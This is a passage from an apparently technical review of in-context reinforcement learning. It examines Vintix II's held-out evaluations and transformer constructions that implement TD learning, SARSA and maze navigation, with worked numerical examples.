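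*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) switched to decision pretraining, which trains the network to predict the right action given a record of the task. It also expanded the data to 209 tasks in ten domains, with about 710 million steps, and enlarged the network from 300 million to 928 million parameters. The new domains include driving, heating and cooling buildings, and controlling a humanoid body.

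The original decision-pretrained transformer outputs a probability for each possible action, which doesn't work when an action is a list of real numbers. Predicting a single average action can also go wrong. If a demonstrator sometimes passes a post on the left (−1) and sometimes on the right (+1), the average is 0, straight into the post. Vintix II instead uses flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into an action. In training, the program draws noise x₀ and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with the demonstrator's action a*:

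x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·a*.

The network then learns a velocity v by minimising

‖v(h, x_t, t) − (a* − x₀)‖²,

where h is the transformer's summary of the context and current observation. If x₀ is −0.5, a* is 1 and t is 0.4, then x_t is 0.1 and the target velocity is 1.5. To act, the agent draws fresh noise and follows v in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1. Some starting points lead to −1 and others to +1, so the agent samples from the actions the demonstrator might take, much as the bandit version sampled arms. The sampled actions became less varied as Polubarov and colleagues added demonstrator data to the context. That is consistent with posterior sampling, but any imitator that grows more certain would show the same narrowing.

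Temporal-difference (TD) learning is less likely here because each context entry holds an observation, an action and a reward, but not the next observation, and the training program shuffles the entries. A TD error requires the value of the next state, so the network would have to guess which state came next. The next observation was left out because including it did not affect performance, which is weak evidence that the agent wasn't relying on it.

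### What changed in each held-out test

Vintix II's task tables list 46 held-out tasks in nine domains, plus the 11 MuJoCo tasks with altered physics. The grouping below is a judgement, since some tests change several things at once. The agent starts either with an empty context, so that it can learn only from its own experience, or with 2,500 steps of demonstrator play in its context.

| What changed | Held-out tests | Empty context | Demonstrations |
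|---|---|---|---|
| A parameter | Industrial-Benchmark: 5 higher setpoints | 1.0 on all | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| A parameter of the physics | MuJoCo: 11 tasks with new viscosity and gravity | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Dynamics or surroundings | SinerGym: 11 building tasks in mixed weather | −0.1 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| | CityLearn: 4 new months of energy use | 0.8 on all | 0.8 on all |
| | MetaDrive: 4 driving tasks | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
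| | ControlGym: 3 physical systems | 1.0, 1.0, −4.5 | 1.0 on all |
| Dynamics and body | Kinetix: 6 2D physics tasks | 0.0 to 1.0 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| Goal | HumEnv: 3 humanoid tasks | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Goal and objects | Meta-World: 5 robot-arm tasks | 0.0 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| | Bi-DexHands: 4 two-handed tasks | −1.3 to 0.3 | −1.2 to 0.3 |
| Input and action format | Bi-DexHands: 1 hand-over task | counted as 0 | counted as 0 |
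| Whole domain | none | – | – |

Good results on a new parameter value rule out very few explanations other than a learned reinforcement-learning algorithm. The training setpoints in Industrial-Benchmark ran from 0 to 75, and the test setpoints began at 80. A network might do well on those tests by recognising the nearest training task and replaying that task's policy, or by following a single fixed policy throughout.

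Testing an agent on a new goal is more informative if the agent can't see the goal. Reliable success would rule out strict task recognition, but the agent could still be using the shortcut of returning to where it found reward, or doing Bayesian inference over a family of possible goals.

Success under new dynamics can rule out a fixed policy, but only if the old policy fails under them. Even then, the agent might be recognising the most similar training dynamics, or inferring the new ones from a prior that covers them. Some test environments also barely differ from the training ones. Judging by their labels, two of the four MetaDrive tests use roads from the training set, with traffic cones added or removed. The demonstrators' scores support this, since they differ by at most about 3% between each of these tests and its matching training environment.

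Shortcuts are less likely to work when a test task has both new objects and new goals. An agent can't learn to turn a lock just by returning to a rewarded spot, although skills from opening and closing doors in training might carry over.

Success with a new input and action format would show that an agent isn't relying on a rule tied to particular inputs. Success in a new domain that the training family could not have produced would also rule out Bayesian inference over that family. If the agent improved because of the rewards it received, a general learning procedure would then be the natural explanation. Vintix II can't be tested in either way because each format needs its own trained encoder and decoder. The hand-over task had an unfamiliar format, so the researchers assigned it a score of 0.

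The agent therefore succeeds most consistently in the tests that exclude the least. Its best cold-start result on a new Meta-World task is 0.6, for locking a door. These low scores don't meet Marks's demand, though they may partly reflect an unreasonable test, since Polubarov and colleagues cite earlier arguments that adapting to these five tasks without additional information is unrealistic.

Vintix II improves on Vintix when both receive demonstrations. The reported gains in normalised score were 63% on Meta-World, 17% on Bi-DexHands and 4% on MuJoCo, even though Vintix II received only 2,500 steps of demonstrations and Vintix received 5,000. We can't attribute the gains to decision pretraining alone, because the amount of data and the network size also changed. Without demonstrations, Vintix II scored 0.2 at unlocking a door, compared with 0.47 for Vintix. That comparison is also confounded,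 because only the later experiments kept the goal position fixed between episodes.

### Good scores without learning from reward

An agent may do well on an unfamiliar task because the policy it starts with already works. On the training tasks in Kinetix, ControlGym, MuJoCo and MetaDrive, Vintix II performed nearly as well as the demonstrators in its first episode. This is unsurprising in MuJoCo, because seven of the 11 tasks have a combination of input and action sizes that no other MuJoCo task shares, so the network can use those sizes to identify the task before its first action.

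Altering the physics may do little to distinguish a network that adapts from one that replays its training policy. On the inverted pendulum, the demonstrator's score fell from 1,000 under normal physics to 222 under the new settings, which suggests that nobody retrained it for them. If so, a network that replayed the training policy unchanged would also score about 222, or about 1 after scaling.

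Polubarov and colleagues plot scores episode by episode only for training tasks. For the held-out tasks they give one score per condition, so we can't tell whether the agent improved to 0.6 at locking a door or scored that from the start. For the altered MuJoCo tasks, the first Vintix paper plotted learning curves, which are better evidence of adaptation than a final score. They show that the agent needed more episodes than usual to reach the demonstrators' level.

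Even a rising curve may not reflect learning from reward. When gravity is 10% stronger, an agent can observe that a body falls faster than expected and correct its movements without seeing any reward. AdA can discover a hidden rule by watching two objects vanish. To distinguish this kind of learning from learning from reward, researchers could run the same agent with the rewards blanked out or shuffled. Vintix II's experiments don't include such a run.

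Demonstrations raise the same problem more sharply. On a held-out task in which the robot arm inserts an object, Vintix II scored 0.1 from its own experience and 1.0 after seeing demonstrations. It needed the demonstrations to succeed, so it had evidently not memorised a complete solution. But an agent can copy demonstrations while ignoring the rewards. The researchers call this ability in-context imitation and acknowledge that the agent explores poorly at test time. A general reinforcement-learning algorithm would need to explore to solve this task without demonstrations.

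### What the averages leave out

Vintix II's domain scores are interquartile means, which drop the lowest and highest quarters of the results and average the rest. This keeps a few outlier runs from distorting the score, but it can also exclude the tasks on which the agent consistently fails.

The researchers tested the agent on the 45 Meta-World training tasks, with goal positions it had not seen in training, and report a score of 85% from an empty context. The plain average of the 45 task scores is about 71%. The agent scored 0.2 or less on nine tasks, including pushing a coffee cup and picking an object out of a hole. With demonstrations, it scored at least 1.0 on all 45, so the arm was capable of every task, but the agent could not find the solution to those nine from its own attempts.

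Polubarov and colleagues also report that, on unseen tasks in eight of the ten domains, the agent does as well starting from an empty context as it does starting with demonstrations. HumEnv counts as one of the eight, although the agent stays near random play in both conditions. ControlGym counts too, because the agent scores 1.0 on its two easier systems either way. On the third system, which follows the Schrödinger equation, demonstrations raise the score from −4.5 to 1.0. A score of −4.5 means the agent incurred about five and a half times the penalty of random play.

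A mean score can also be far from the score on any individual task. With demonstrations, the scores on the five unseen Meta-World tasks are 0, 0, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.58. The AdA paper partly addresses this problem by reporting the 20th percentile alongside the median, which shows whether an improvement reaches the harder tasks.

### Whether the context is long enough

Marks's other objection, that a limited context can't hold enough observations of a large, random environment, can be put in numbers.

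Suppose an agent must estimate how often each action in each state leads to a good outcome. If the true chance is about a half, it needs around 100 observations of a state-action pair to bring the standard error down to 0.05. Vintix II's context holds 4,096 entries, enough for that precision on about 40 pairs. A grid with 1,000 squares and four moves has 4,000 pairs, so the context could hold only about one observation of each.

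Pretraining can reduce how much an agent has to learn from context. If its weights already contain the layout of the grid and only the goal is unknown, one reward may be enough. This answers the objection for practical purposes, but it weakens the claim that the agent has learned a general algorithm, because an agent that needs less context must already have more of the solution in its weights.

When the AdA team increased the agent's effective memory from 600 to 4,200 steps, its scores rose, especially on harder tasks and when it had more trials. Scores on five-trial tests, which last at most 1,500 steps, kept improving even as the memory grew beyond 1,800 steps. The team attributes this to the network using stored activations more easily than older information that those activations carry only indirectly. A context may therefore need to be longer than the experience it has to hold.

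Vintix's context held 8,192 steps, and Polubarov and colleagues cite *RELIC* (Elawady and colleagues, 2024), whose title refers to 64,000 steps of in-context reinforcement learning. How much an agent can learn within a given number of steps depends on the task. Vintix II's 4,096 steps hold about 40 episodes with the Meta-World arm but only about four of MuJoCo's 1,000-step episodes. When the researchers increased the demonstrations from 500 to 4,000 steps, performance improved in Meta-World, Industrial-Benchmark and SinerGym and stayed about the same elsewhere.

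Context length doesn't explain all the failures, though. In the insertion task, Vintix II scored perfectly when its context held 2,500 steps of demonstrations. When it had to learn from its own experience, it scored only 0.1, even though the context had room for 4,096 steps. A longer context would have held more of its unsuccessful attempts, which might help an agent that explores well, but Vintix II apparently explores poorly.

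## Transformers whose weights match temporal-difference learning

Vintix II is a large network, and its tests measure only scores. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) trained a much smaller transformer, with 162 weights, few enough to show in one figure. They compared the trained weights with weights they had derived by hand for temporal-difference (TD) learning, and the two sets matched closely. This match is evidence about the network's internal steps, which scores can't provide.

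The network performs a small task called policy evaluation. It receives a record of the states and rewards that result from following a fixed policy in an environment, and it predicts the value of one state without choosing any actions.

### How one layer performs a TD update

Each state s has a feature vector φ(s), a list of d numbers that describes it. The estimated value of s is the dot product w · φ(s), and the algorithm's job is to find a good vector w. (This w is separate from the network's trained weights.) For a transition with reward r, from a state with features φ to one with features φ′, the TD error is

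δ = r + γ w · φ′ − w · φ.

Batch TD computes this error for all n transitions in the context and then updates w once:

w ← w + (α/n) Σᵢ δᵢφᵢ.

Wang and colleagues give the network a matrix Z with one column per transition and a final column for the query, the state whose value the network should predict.

| Rows of Z | Column for transition i | Query column |
|---|---|---|
| Top d rows | φᵢ | φ_q |
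| Middle d rows | γφᵢ′ | 0 |
| Bottom row | rᵢ | 0 |

The transformer uses linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the normalisation of ordinary attention. Scores between columns act directly as weights and can be negative. Each layer computes

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ).

The matrix Q determines the scores, P determines what information a column passes on and where that information goes, and M is a fixed mask that prevents any column from using the query.

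In the hand-derived solution, P is zero except for a 1 in the bottom-right corner, so a layer reads and changes only the bottom row of Z. Q has −αI in its upper-left d × d block, αI in the block to the right of that, and zeros elsewhere (I is the identity matrix). The score with which column j draws on column i is then

αφᵢ · (γφⱼ′ − φⱼ).

Write yⱼ for the bottom entry of column j. One layer changes it to

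yⱼ + (α/n) Σᵢ yᵢφᵢ · (γφⱼ′ − φⱼ).

At the start, yⱼ is the reward rⱼ, which is also the TD error when w is zero. Now suppose that at some layer every yⱼ equals the TD error for the current w, which is rⱼ + w · (γφⱼ′ − φⱼ). Putting this into the expression above gives a new bottom entry of

rⱼ + (w + (α/n) Σᵢ δᵢφᵢ) · (γφⱼ′ − φⱼ).

The first bracket is w after one batch TD update, so the new entry is the TD error for the updated w. The same argument applies to each later layer, and L layers therefore perform L updates. The query column has no reward or next state, so its bottom entry is −w · φ_q, and flipping the sign gives the estimated value.

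The network carries TD errors forward in the slots that originally held rewards. No column ever contains w, which is represented only through its effect on those errors.

The derivation still works with any d × d matrix C in place of αI. Wang and colleagues also found weights for three related algorithms. The residual-gradient method needs only a different Q. The other two need changes to the network itself. One uses a different mask, and the other uses a second attention head and an extra row of Z as memory.

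### A cycle of two states

An example environment alternates between states A and B. The reward is 0 for leaving A and 1 for leaving B, and the discount factor is 0.5. The true values satisfy V(A) = 0.5V(B) and V(B) = 1 + 0.5V(A), so V(A) = 2/3 and V(B) = 4/3. The features are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, the context contains one transition of each kind, and the step size α is 1.

| | A → B | B → A | Query: A |
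|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the state | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 × features of the next state | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom row at the start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom row after one layer | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom row after two layers | 0.25 | 0.3125 | −0.125 |

In the first layer, only the transition out of B has a non-zero error. Averaging over two transitions halves it, so the estimates for (A, B) become (0, 0.5). In the second layer, the transition out of A has an error of 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.25, because it leads to B, whose estimated value is now 0.5. The transition out of B has an error of 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding half of each error to the estimates gives (0.125, 0.75).

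Every estimate is zero in layer one, so bootstrapping, the use of one estimate to correct another, can only begin in layer two. A single layer makes the same update as one step of ordinary regression on the immediate reward. A one-layer network that matches TD therefore matches that regression equally well.

TD changes only the estimate for the state the agent left, whereas the residual-gradient method also changes the estimate for the next state, because it minimises the squared TD error by true gradient descent. It replaces φᵢ in the update with φᵢ − γφᵢ′. In the cycle, the reward for leaving B therefore enters A's update with a negative sign.

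The same transformer architecture can implement all three algorithms with the same P. Only four blocks of Q differ, listed here in the order upper left, upper middle, middle left and centre.

| Algorithm | Blocks of Q | (A, B) after one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TD | −I, I, 0, 0 | (0, 0.5) | (0.125, 0.75) |
| Regression on immediate reward | −I, 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.75) |
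| Residual gradient | −I, I, I, −I | (−0.25, 0.5) | (−0.09, 0.56) |

After two layers, TD and regression still give the same estimate for B and differ only in their estimate for A. Comparing average errors over many states could easily miss this difference, but the weights show it directly.

The number of layers limits how far the calculation gets. With step size 1, three TD layers give (0.25, 0.91), a long way from (0.67, 1.33), while fifteen layers give about (0.65, 1.32). In their opening demonstration, Wang and colleagues used a 15-layer transformer with weights of the hand-derived form, and its average error over 300 random tasks fell as the context grew.

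### What training found

Showing that suitable weights exist, as Lin and colleagues also did in their theory of imitation, does not show that training finds them. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer transformer from small random weights. All three layers shared the same two 9 × 9 matrices, P and Q, and training could change every entry.

The training tasks were versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test environment. Each had ten states, and from most of them the process moved ahead one or two states, with randomly chosen probabilities. Every task had new features, rewards and transition probabilities. The network received 30 transitions at a time, with four features per state and a discount factor of 0.9.

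The training procedure was itself a form of TD. If v̂ is the network's prediction for the query state and v̂′ is its prediction for the next state, with the context moved on by one step, training changes the network's weights θ by

η (r + γv̂′ − v̂) ∇v̂,

where η is a learning rate and ∇v̂ is the direction in which v̂ increases fastest. This update pushes the network towards accurate predictions but doesn't specify how it should compute them.

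After 4,000 tasks, the weights had taken the hand-derived form. P was close to zero outside its bottom-right corner, and the two upper blocks of Q were close to −I and I. These values are averages over 30 training runs and can hide differences between runs, so Wang and colleagues also tracked the average *absolute* value of all the entries that should be zero. It stayed near zero, which can't result from positive and negative values cancelling out.

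Each matrix was divided by its largest entry before plotting, and the signs of both matrices were flipped where necessary. Flipping both signs does not change the computation, and rescaling changes only the step size. The plot therefore shows which algorithm the network runs but not its step size.

Networks with two and four layers gave the same result. The one-layer network ended up without the upper-middle block of Q, but this is weak evidence about which weights training tends to produce. That block multiplies the query's next-state entries, which are all zero, so in a one-layer network it doesn't affect the output and its loss gradient is zero.

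When Wang and colleagues gave each of three layers its own weights, the first layer came close to the hand-derived form, but the upper-middle block faded in later layers. They suggest that the layers take on slightly different roles. Some fading is also expected because the block again has almost no influence on the output in the final layer. The full network's predictions still closely matched those of batch TD.

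In-context TD did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task. The two-state cycle shows why fixed transitions might remove the need for it. If A always leads to B and B to A, the values are

V(A) = 4/3 · r_A + 2/3 · r_B and V(B) = 2/3 · r_A + 4/3 · r_B,

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for leaving each state. A network can store the numbers 4/3 and 2/3 in its weights and get exact values in one step. In fact, it can store them in the matrix C. A single layer with

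C = 2 × [4/3, 2/3; 2/3, 4/3]

returns exactly (2/3, 4/3) in the example, and the general theorem would still count it as one step of "preconditioned" TD. Someone who knew only that a network performs preconditioned TD could not tell whether it had learned a general method or memorised the environment.

This is why it matters that the trained C was close to a multiple of the identity, which contains no such knowledge. That result depends on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues drew every feature from the same symmetric distribution, so no feature was more useful than another on average, and nothing in training favored treating them differently. In a real environment with fixed, meaningful features, training might well store such knowledge in C.

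In the first of two checks outside the original setup, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention. They had no hand-derived weights for this network, so they compared its predictions with those of batch TD. The value estimates were close, and the best linear approximation of the network's estimates became more like TD's w during training. But the two responded differently to small changes in the query's features. This was expected because a softmax network isn't linear in those features. Agreement improved on tasks where the true values are a linear function of the features. These results show that the two methods produce similar outputs, but they don't establish how the softmax network computes them.

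The second check used CartPole, a simulated cart that carries a pole. Across 10,000 tasks with varying masses, gravity and other physical settings, the weights again approached the hand-derived form, with some noise. The network only predicted values. A random policy pushed the cart left or right, and the rewards were random numbers unrelated to keeping the pole up.

### What the theorems cover

The derivation of the TD update proves that suitable weights exist for any number of layers and any numbers in the prompt. If a trained network had exactly these weights, we would know what it does on every task with the same number of features, including tasks unlike anything in training, an assurance that held-out tests can't give. But trained weights match only approximately, and small stray entries could matter when features or rewards are much larger than in training.

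The second theorem is about training and is much narrower. It covers a one-layer network trained with average updates instead of noisy ones, and features whose distribution is symmetric and independent of the rewards and transitions. Wang and colleagues define a set of weights in which P has one free number η in its bottom-right corner, and Q has cI in its upper-left block and c′I in the block below. They prove that this set is invariant, meaning that training never leaves it after entering.

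Training could end up in the invariant set, but the theorem does not show that it does. The set includes networks that perform one TD step (c′ = 0) and networks that perform one residual-gradient step (c′ = −c), which would give (−0.25, 0.5) in the two-state cycle. So the theorem doesn't explain why training produces TD rather than the residual-gradient method. It also covers only a single layer starting from w = 0, so none of its TD steps involves bootstrapping.

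Only the experiments with two or more layers, therefore, provide evidence that a network learns to bootstrap. That evidence is good because the relevant block of Q appeared without anyone requiring it. Wang and colleagues compare the result to the history of their field, in which TD became the favoured method after much trial and error. TD may have emerged in the network for a simpler reason. A three-layer network has only three updates to approach the true values, and the residual-gradient method usually converges more slowly. In the cycle, that method's first step moves A's estimate in the wrong direction. Training for accurate predictions would then favour TD whether or not the training procedure was a form of TD. Training the same network directly on the true values would test this.

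### Softmax attention

Practical transformers use softmax attention, which the hand-derived weights don't cover. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, derived weights for this case. The resulting algorithm, which they call weighted softmax TD, keeps a separate value estimate for each state in the record and updates it by

v(s) ← v(s) + α Σₖ K(sₖ, s) δₖ.

Here sₖ is the state that transition k started from, and K(sₖ, s) is a softmax weight that is larger when the features of sₖ and s are more alike. TD errors from states similar to s therefore have more influence on the update to its value estimate.

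In the two-state cycle, a state's similarity is 1 with itself and 0 with the other state, so the softmax weights are e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73 for itself and 0.27 for the other. With α = 1, one layer gives estimates of (0.27, 0.73). Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so some of B's reward leaks to A and makes A's estimate positive without any bootstrapping.

Xie and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as layers and transitions are added, provided that the leakage is small. On average, each state must give more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to earlier occurrences of itself. The threshold is 75% in the cycle, which the example just misses, although its estimates converge anyway. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises to 95%, and the guaranteed reduction in error per layer is a fixed fraction that is always below 5%.

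They also prove that the constructed weights minimise a training loss, defined as the size of the average update that TD training would make to the weights. Opposite updates cancel in this average, so the loss can be zero even when individual updates are not. According to Xie and colleagues, *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* had already established such a result for linear attention. The softmax result holds in the limit as first the length of the record and then the number of layers goes to infinity. For finite networks, one term in the bound is proportional to L(2 + γ)^(2L)/n, which is about 178 for the three layers (L) and ten transitions (n) in their experiments, so the bound is unlikely to be informative there. Other weights may also minimise the loss, and training is not guaranteed to reach a minimum.

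In the experiments, the trained weights showed the expected pattern. The network learned to add the reward and the discounted next value, subtract the current value, and match similar states. But it had more help than the linear network. A fixed operation multiplied each estimate by γ and moved it to the preceding transition, where TD needs it. Other restrictions prevented the network from overwriting features or letting rewards influence which states attended to each other. The pattern still appeared when Xie and colleagues relaxed the restriction on rewards, but to speed up training they forced each position to put 68% to 80% of its attention on itself.

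They also chose which weights to display by finding the point in training when the weights best matched the construction. The match shows that training can pass through a TD-like solution, but it is weaker evidence that training settles there than the final weights in the linear experiments.

### SARSA and actor-critic

An agent that wants to improve its policy needs to know the value of actions. SARSA is a TD method for this purpose. It estimates Q(s, a) under the agent's current policy and uses the error

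δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where a′ is the action that the agent actually took in s′. Q-learning would instead take the maximum over all actions there, an operation that linear attention has no simple way to perform.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) constructs a one-layer linear transformer that performs a batch SARSA update. The prompt contains the transitions and the current w, and the output is the updated w. The attention score between a transition and the column that holds w equals the TD error, and the content the transition passes on is αφ. Multiplying each score by its content, summing over the transitions and dividing by n gives the SARSA update.

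Because the prompt supplies w, w can be nonzero, and even a single layer can bootstrap. Given w = (0, 0.5) and the transitions of the two-state cycle (with one action available in each state), this layer returns (0.125, 0.75). Wang and colleagues' network reaches these values only in its second layer.

Each of these three constructions puts the TD error in a different place. The linear network of Wang and colleagues replaces the reward in each column with the TD error, the softmax network includes it in the content that attention passes on, and the SARSA network uses it as the attention score. A researcher who looked in only one of these places could miss TD errors that a network computes elsewhere.

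This may also explain one of Liang and Lai's results with nonlinear attention. A network with two attention heads and the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, matched SARSA, but networks with one ReLU head or with softmax did not. ReLU scores and softmax weights are never negative, whereas TD errors can be. Two ReLU heads can together represent a negative value, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

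Liang and Lai give a similar construction for actor-critic methods, which keep a value estimate (the critic) and a separate set of numbers that determine the policy (the actor). After each batch, the method makes actions with positive TD errors more likely. For every step, the prompt includes the direction in which to move the actor's numbers to make the chosen action more likely. When Liang and Lai replaced this precomputed direction with the raw features it comes from, the transformer no longer recovered the exact update for the actor.

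To train the SARSA network, they computed the correct update with an ordinary program, the teacher, and minimised

½ ‖network's w − teacher's w‖².

This is more direct imitation than Algorithm Distillation, where the training targets are only the source agent's actions. Here the target is the result of the algorithm's own update, so it isn't surprising that a network able to represent the update learns it. The setup does allow stronger mathematical results. Liang and Lai prove that an idealised form of gradient descent converges to correct weights at an exponential rate if the weights start close enough to the correct ones and the training tasks are varied enough. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning.

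The guarantee is local, and it doesn't say that training from ordinary random weights will succeed. In the experiments it did. The blocks of weights that matter started at small random values, and after 5,000 tasks their cosine similarity with the construction was 1.000. (Liang and Lai set the other blocks to zero at the start.)

They then tested the networks on 100 new environments, each with nine states and four actions, drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. The networks closely tracked their teachers, and returns rose from near random to near optimal. The teachers also fell short of the optimum, so the remaining gap came from the algorithm rather than poor imitation. The frozen SARSA network also matched its teacher on a cliff-walking task whose structure was not used in training, and it found the shortest safe path. A network that has learned the formula should match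 its teacher here too, because the formula doesn't depend on where the transitions came from.

### How much the setup decides in advance

Each of the three studies leaves a different part of the work to training.

| | Wang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Liang and Lai (SARSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Linear | Softmax | Linear |
| Supplied in the prompt | Features, discounted next features, reward | Features, reward, two empty slots | Features, discounted next features, reward, current w |
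| Fixed in advance | Mask | Mask, shift of values to the preceding transition, limits on the weights | Place where the new w appears, some blocks starting at zero |
| Training target | Accurate values | Accurate values | The teacher's updated w |
| Layers in the main experiment | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The prompt layout favours TD most visibly in the linear studies. A TD error combines a reward, a state and the next state, and the prompt places all three in one column with the discount already applied, so the network only has to subtract. An Algorithm Distillation-style agent receives observations, actions and rewards as a sequence, and would first have to work out which observation follows which. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compares what several constructions keep in the prompt. Xie and colleagues' prompt contains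 less than Wang and colleagues', only the current state and the reward, but a fixed shift in their construction then aligns each state with the next.

Zhao and colleagues also show that TD needs only the average reward in each state and how often each state follows each other state, and often less, rather than the full record. For the two-state cycle, two columns are enough to reproduce every TD estimate, however many transitions the agent has seen. A network that summarised its history this way could still compute TD estimates, although its attention would look nothing like that of the hand-derived solution.

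The architecture matters too. Linear attention multiplies columns together, which a TD update requires, and sharing weights between layers encourages an algorithm that repeats the same step. For comparison, Wang and colleagues showed that a purely linear recurrent network cannot compute a TD error. They also trained a nonlinear one, which got worse as the context grew. But it had only four units per layer to store everything it had read, while the transformer could look back at all 30 transitions, so this result doesn't show that recurrent networks in general are unable to learn TD.

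Together with the symmetric features, these choices leave few algorithms for training to find. If every block of Q has to treat all features alike, as the one-layer theorem suggests, each block reduces to a single number, and the four numbers in the earlier table determine whether the model implements TD, regression or the residual-gradient method. Training still had to find the values that produce TD, and it did so consistently. But this is better evidence that training leads to TD rather than a few similar algorithms than that a transformer trained to predict values will develop TD on its own. A large network with separate tokens, unshared layers and meaningful features could implement far more alternatives, which is one reason researchers who found TD-like features in a language model had to use other methods.

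The training target favours TD least in the two studies that train for accurate values, while Liang and Lai's target favours it almost exclusively. Their experiments are evidence that a transformer can learn SARSA when trained on the result of every SARSA update, but not that it would find SARSA by itself.

### From values to actions

An agent needs more than the values of states under a fixed policy to choose actions well. Suppose an agent in a third state can go to A or B and knows that B has the higher value. It still needs to know which action leads to B. It can get this from a model of the environment or from separate estimates for each action, but the network that Wang and colleagues trained provides neither. The agent must also decide when to try actions whose value is uncertain. Once its choices change, the data it collects changes too, and the value of every state may change. Wang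 and colleagues present policy evaluation as a first step towards understanding control, and list the restriction to it among their limitations.

Liang and Lai come closer, since their SARSA network estimates the values of actions and the estimates lead to better policies. But the network only updates w. An ordinary program stores w, picks the action with the highest estimate (or, at a rate set in the program, a random one to explore), collects 20 more steps and builds the next prompt. In Algorithm Distillation and decision pretraining, by contrast, the network receives the history and outputs the action, or a probability for each action, so any value estimates and any rule for using them must be inside the network.

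A network trained to predict good actions doesn't have to estimate values, as one trained for accurate values does. It could instead search a remembered map or return to where it found reward. The TD results show that attention layers can carry out bootstrapping and that training can produce this behavior. This makes TD a more credible hypothesis for agents trained to predict good actions, but not the default explanation.

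Even the difference between model-free and model-based methods becomes blurred when the whole record is available at once. In Zhao and colleagues' version of batch TD, each state's step size depends on how often the agent visited it, and one update sets the estimates to

V ← r̂ + γP̂V,

where r̂ and P̂ are the average rewards and the transition frequencies in the record. This is also how a planner would evaluate a policy in a model estimated from the same record. For the two-state cycle, both produce (0, 1), then (0.5, 1), then (0.5, 1.25). If a network's estimates followed this sequence, we could describe it as a TD learner or as a planner evaluating a fixed policy, and its value estimates alone would not tell us which description was right.

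## A transformer that navigates mazes without a textbook method

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) analysed a transformer that was trained to output good actions instead of values and had learned to find rewards in two families of mazes. They reconstructed a different strategy for each family and concluded that the transformer's methods fit neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning.

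### Two kinds of maze and a single reward

The network is a three-layer transformer with internal vectors of 512 numbers. As in decision pretraining, it reads a record of exploration and a query state, and learns to predict the optimal action in that state. Each transition in the record occupies a position in the input, called a memory token. Only the prediction at the query counts towards the training loss.

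One family of mazes consists of 5 by 5 grids, and the other consists of seven-layer trees whose corridors branch away from a root. Each state appears in the input as a list of numbers, called its encoding. The test mazes use new encodings, so the network can't have stored in its weights which encoding means the top-left corner. It has to use the remembered transitions to work out how the states connect.

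Once the record contained a single reward, the network's return was close to the maximum. In tests that required a more direct route than those in its record, it succeeded over 60% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

This speed rules out some algorithms. Suppose the reward lies six moves from the root and all Q-values start at zero. One-step Q-learning that goes through the record in order changes only the value of the last move on its first pass, and needs six passes to change the value at the root. In Wang and colleagues' TD construction, if every state has its own feature, each layer carries value back by one move, so three layers would also leave the root's value at zero. But a learner that replayed the same record backwards could change the root's value in one pass, so the speed doesn't rule out every model-free method.

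### Positions and angles in the grid

In Fang and Rajan's reconstruction, the network places the states of a grid on an internal map and then computes the direction from the query state to the reward. Suppose the record contains a move right from state p to state q, a move up from q to state r, and a reward at r. If p is at (0, 0), then q is at (1, 0) and r is at (1, 1). For a query at (x, y) and a reward at (x*, y*), the angle is

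θ = atan2(y* − y, x* − x),

which is the direction of an arrow from the query to the reward. From p the angle is 45°, so right and up are equally good first moves. The record may contain no move up from p, but the network can still choose it, and this would explain how it finds routes it has never seen.

The evidence for the map comes from probes, simple models that Fang and Rajan trained to predict a variable such as position from the network's activations. They also found that the network aligns its internal representations across environments with different encodings. This supports a shared map, because a probe trained on some grids can predict positions in others only if the activations have a similar layout in both.

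The evidence for the angle also comes from a probe. Fang and Rajan fitted the grid probes on training tasks, which had 21 reward cells in total, while the test tasks had only two. The test therefore covers at most 48 pairs of query and reward cells (2 × 24), compared with 504 in training.

The angle is a good guide only in an open grid, where a step along the longer side of the remaining distance always brings the agent closer. If there were a wall in the way, the same step could lead into a dead end. The strategy therefore relies on a regularity of the task family, as did Marks's rule of returning to the rewarded square. The strategy is much more capable than that rule, because the network first has to work out where the unfamiliar encodings belong.

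### What a value probe can and cannot show

The usual model-free learner stores values, so an obvious test is to look for them in the transformer's activations. A probe could decode value from the activations in the grids. That result alone would look like evidence for Q-learning or TD learning.

However, value in an open grid is closely tied to geometry. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a cell's value depends on how many moves it is from the goal. The table shows three cells of a 5 by 5 grid with the goal at (0, 0), where a cell d moves away has value 0.9ᵈ.

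| Cell | Moves to the goal | Value | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0.66 | 4.00 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 0.66 | 3.16 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.66 | 2.83 |

The three cells have the same value but different distances. Over all 25 cells, though, value and distance have a correlation of −0.97, so a linear probe could explain about 95% of the variation in value even if the activations contained only straight-line distance.

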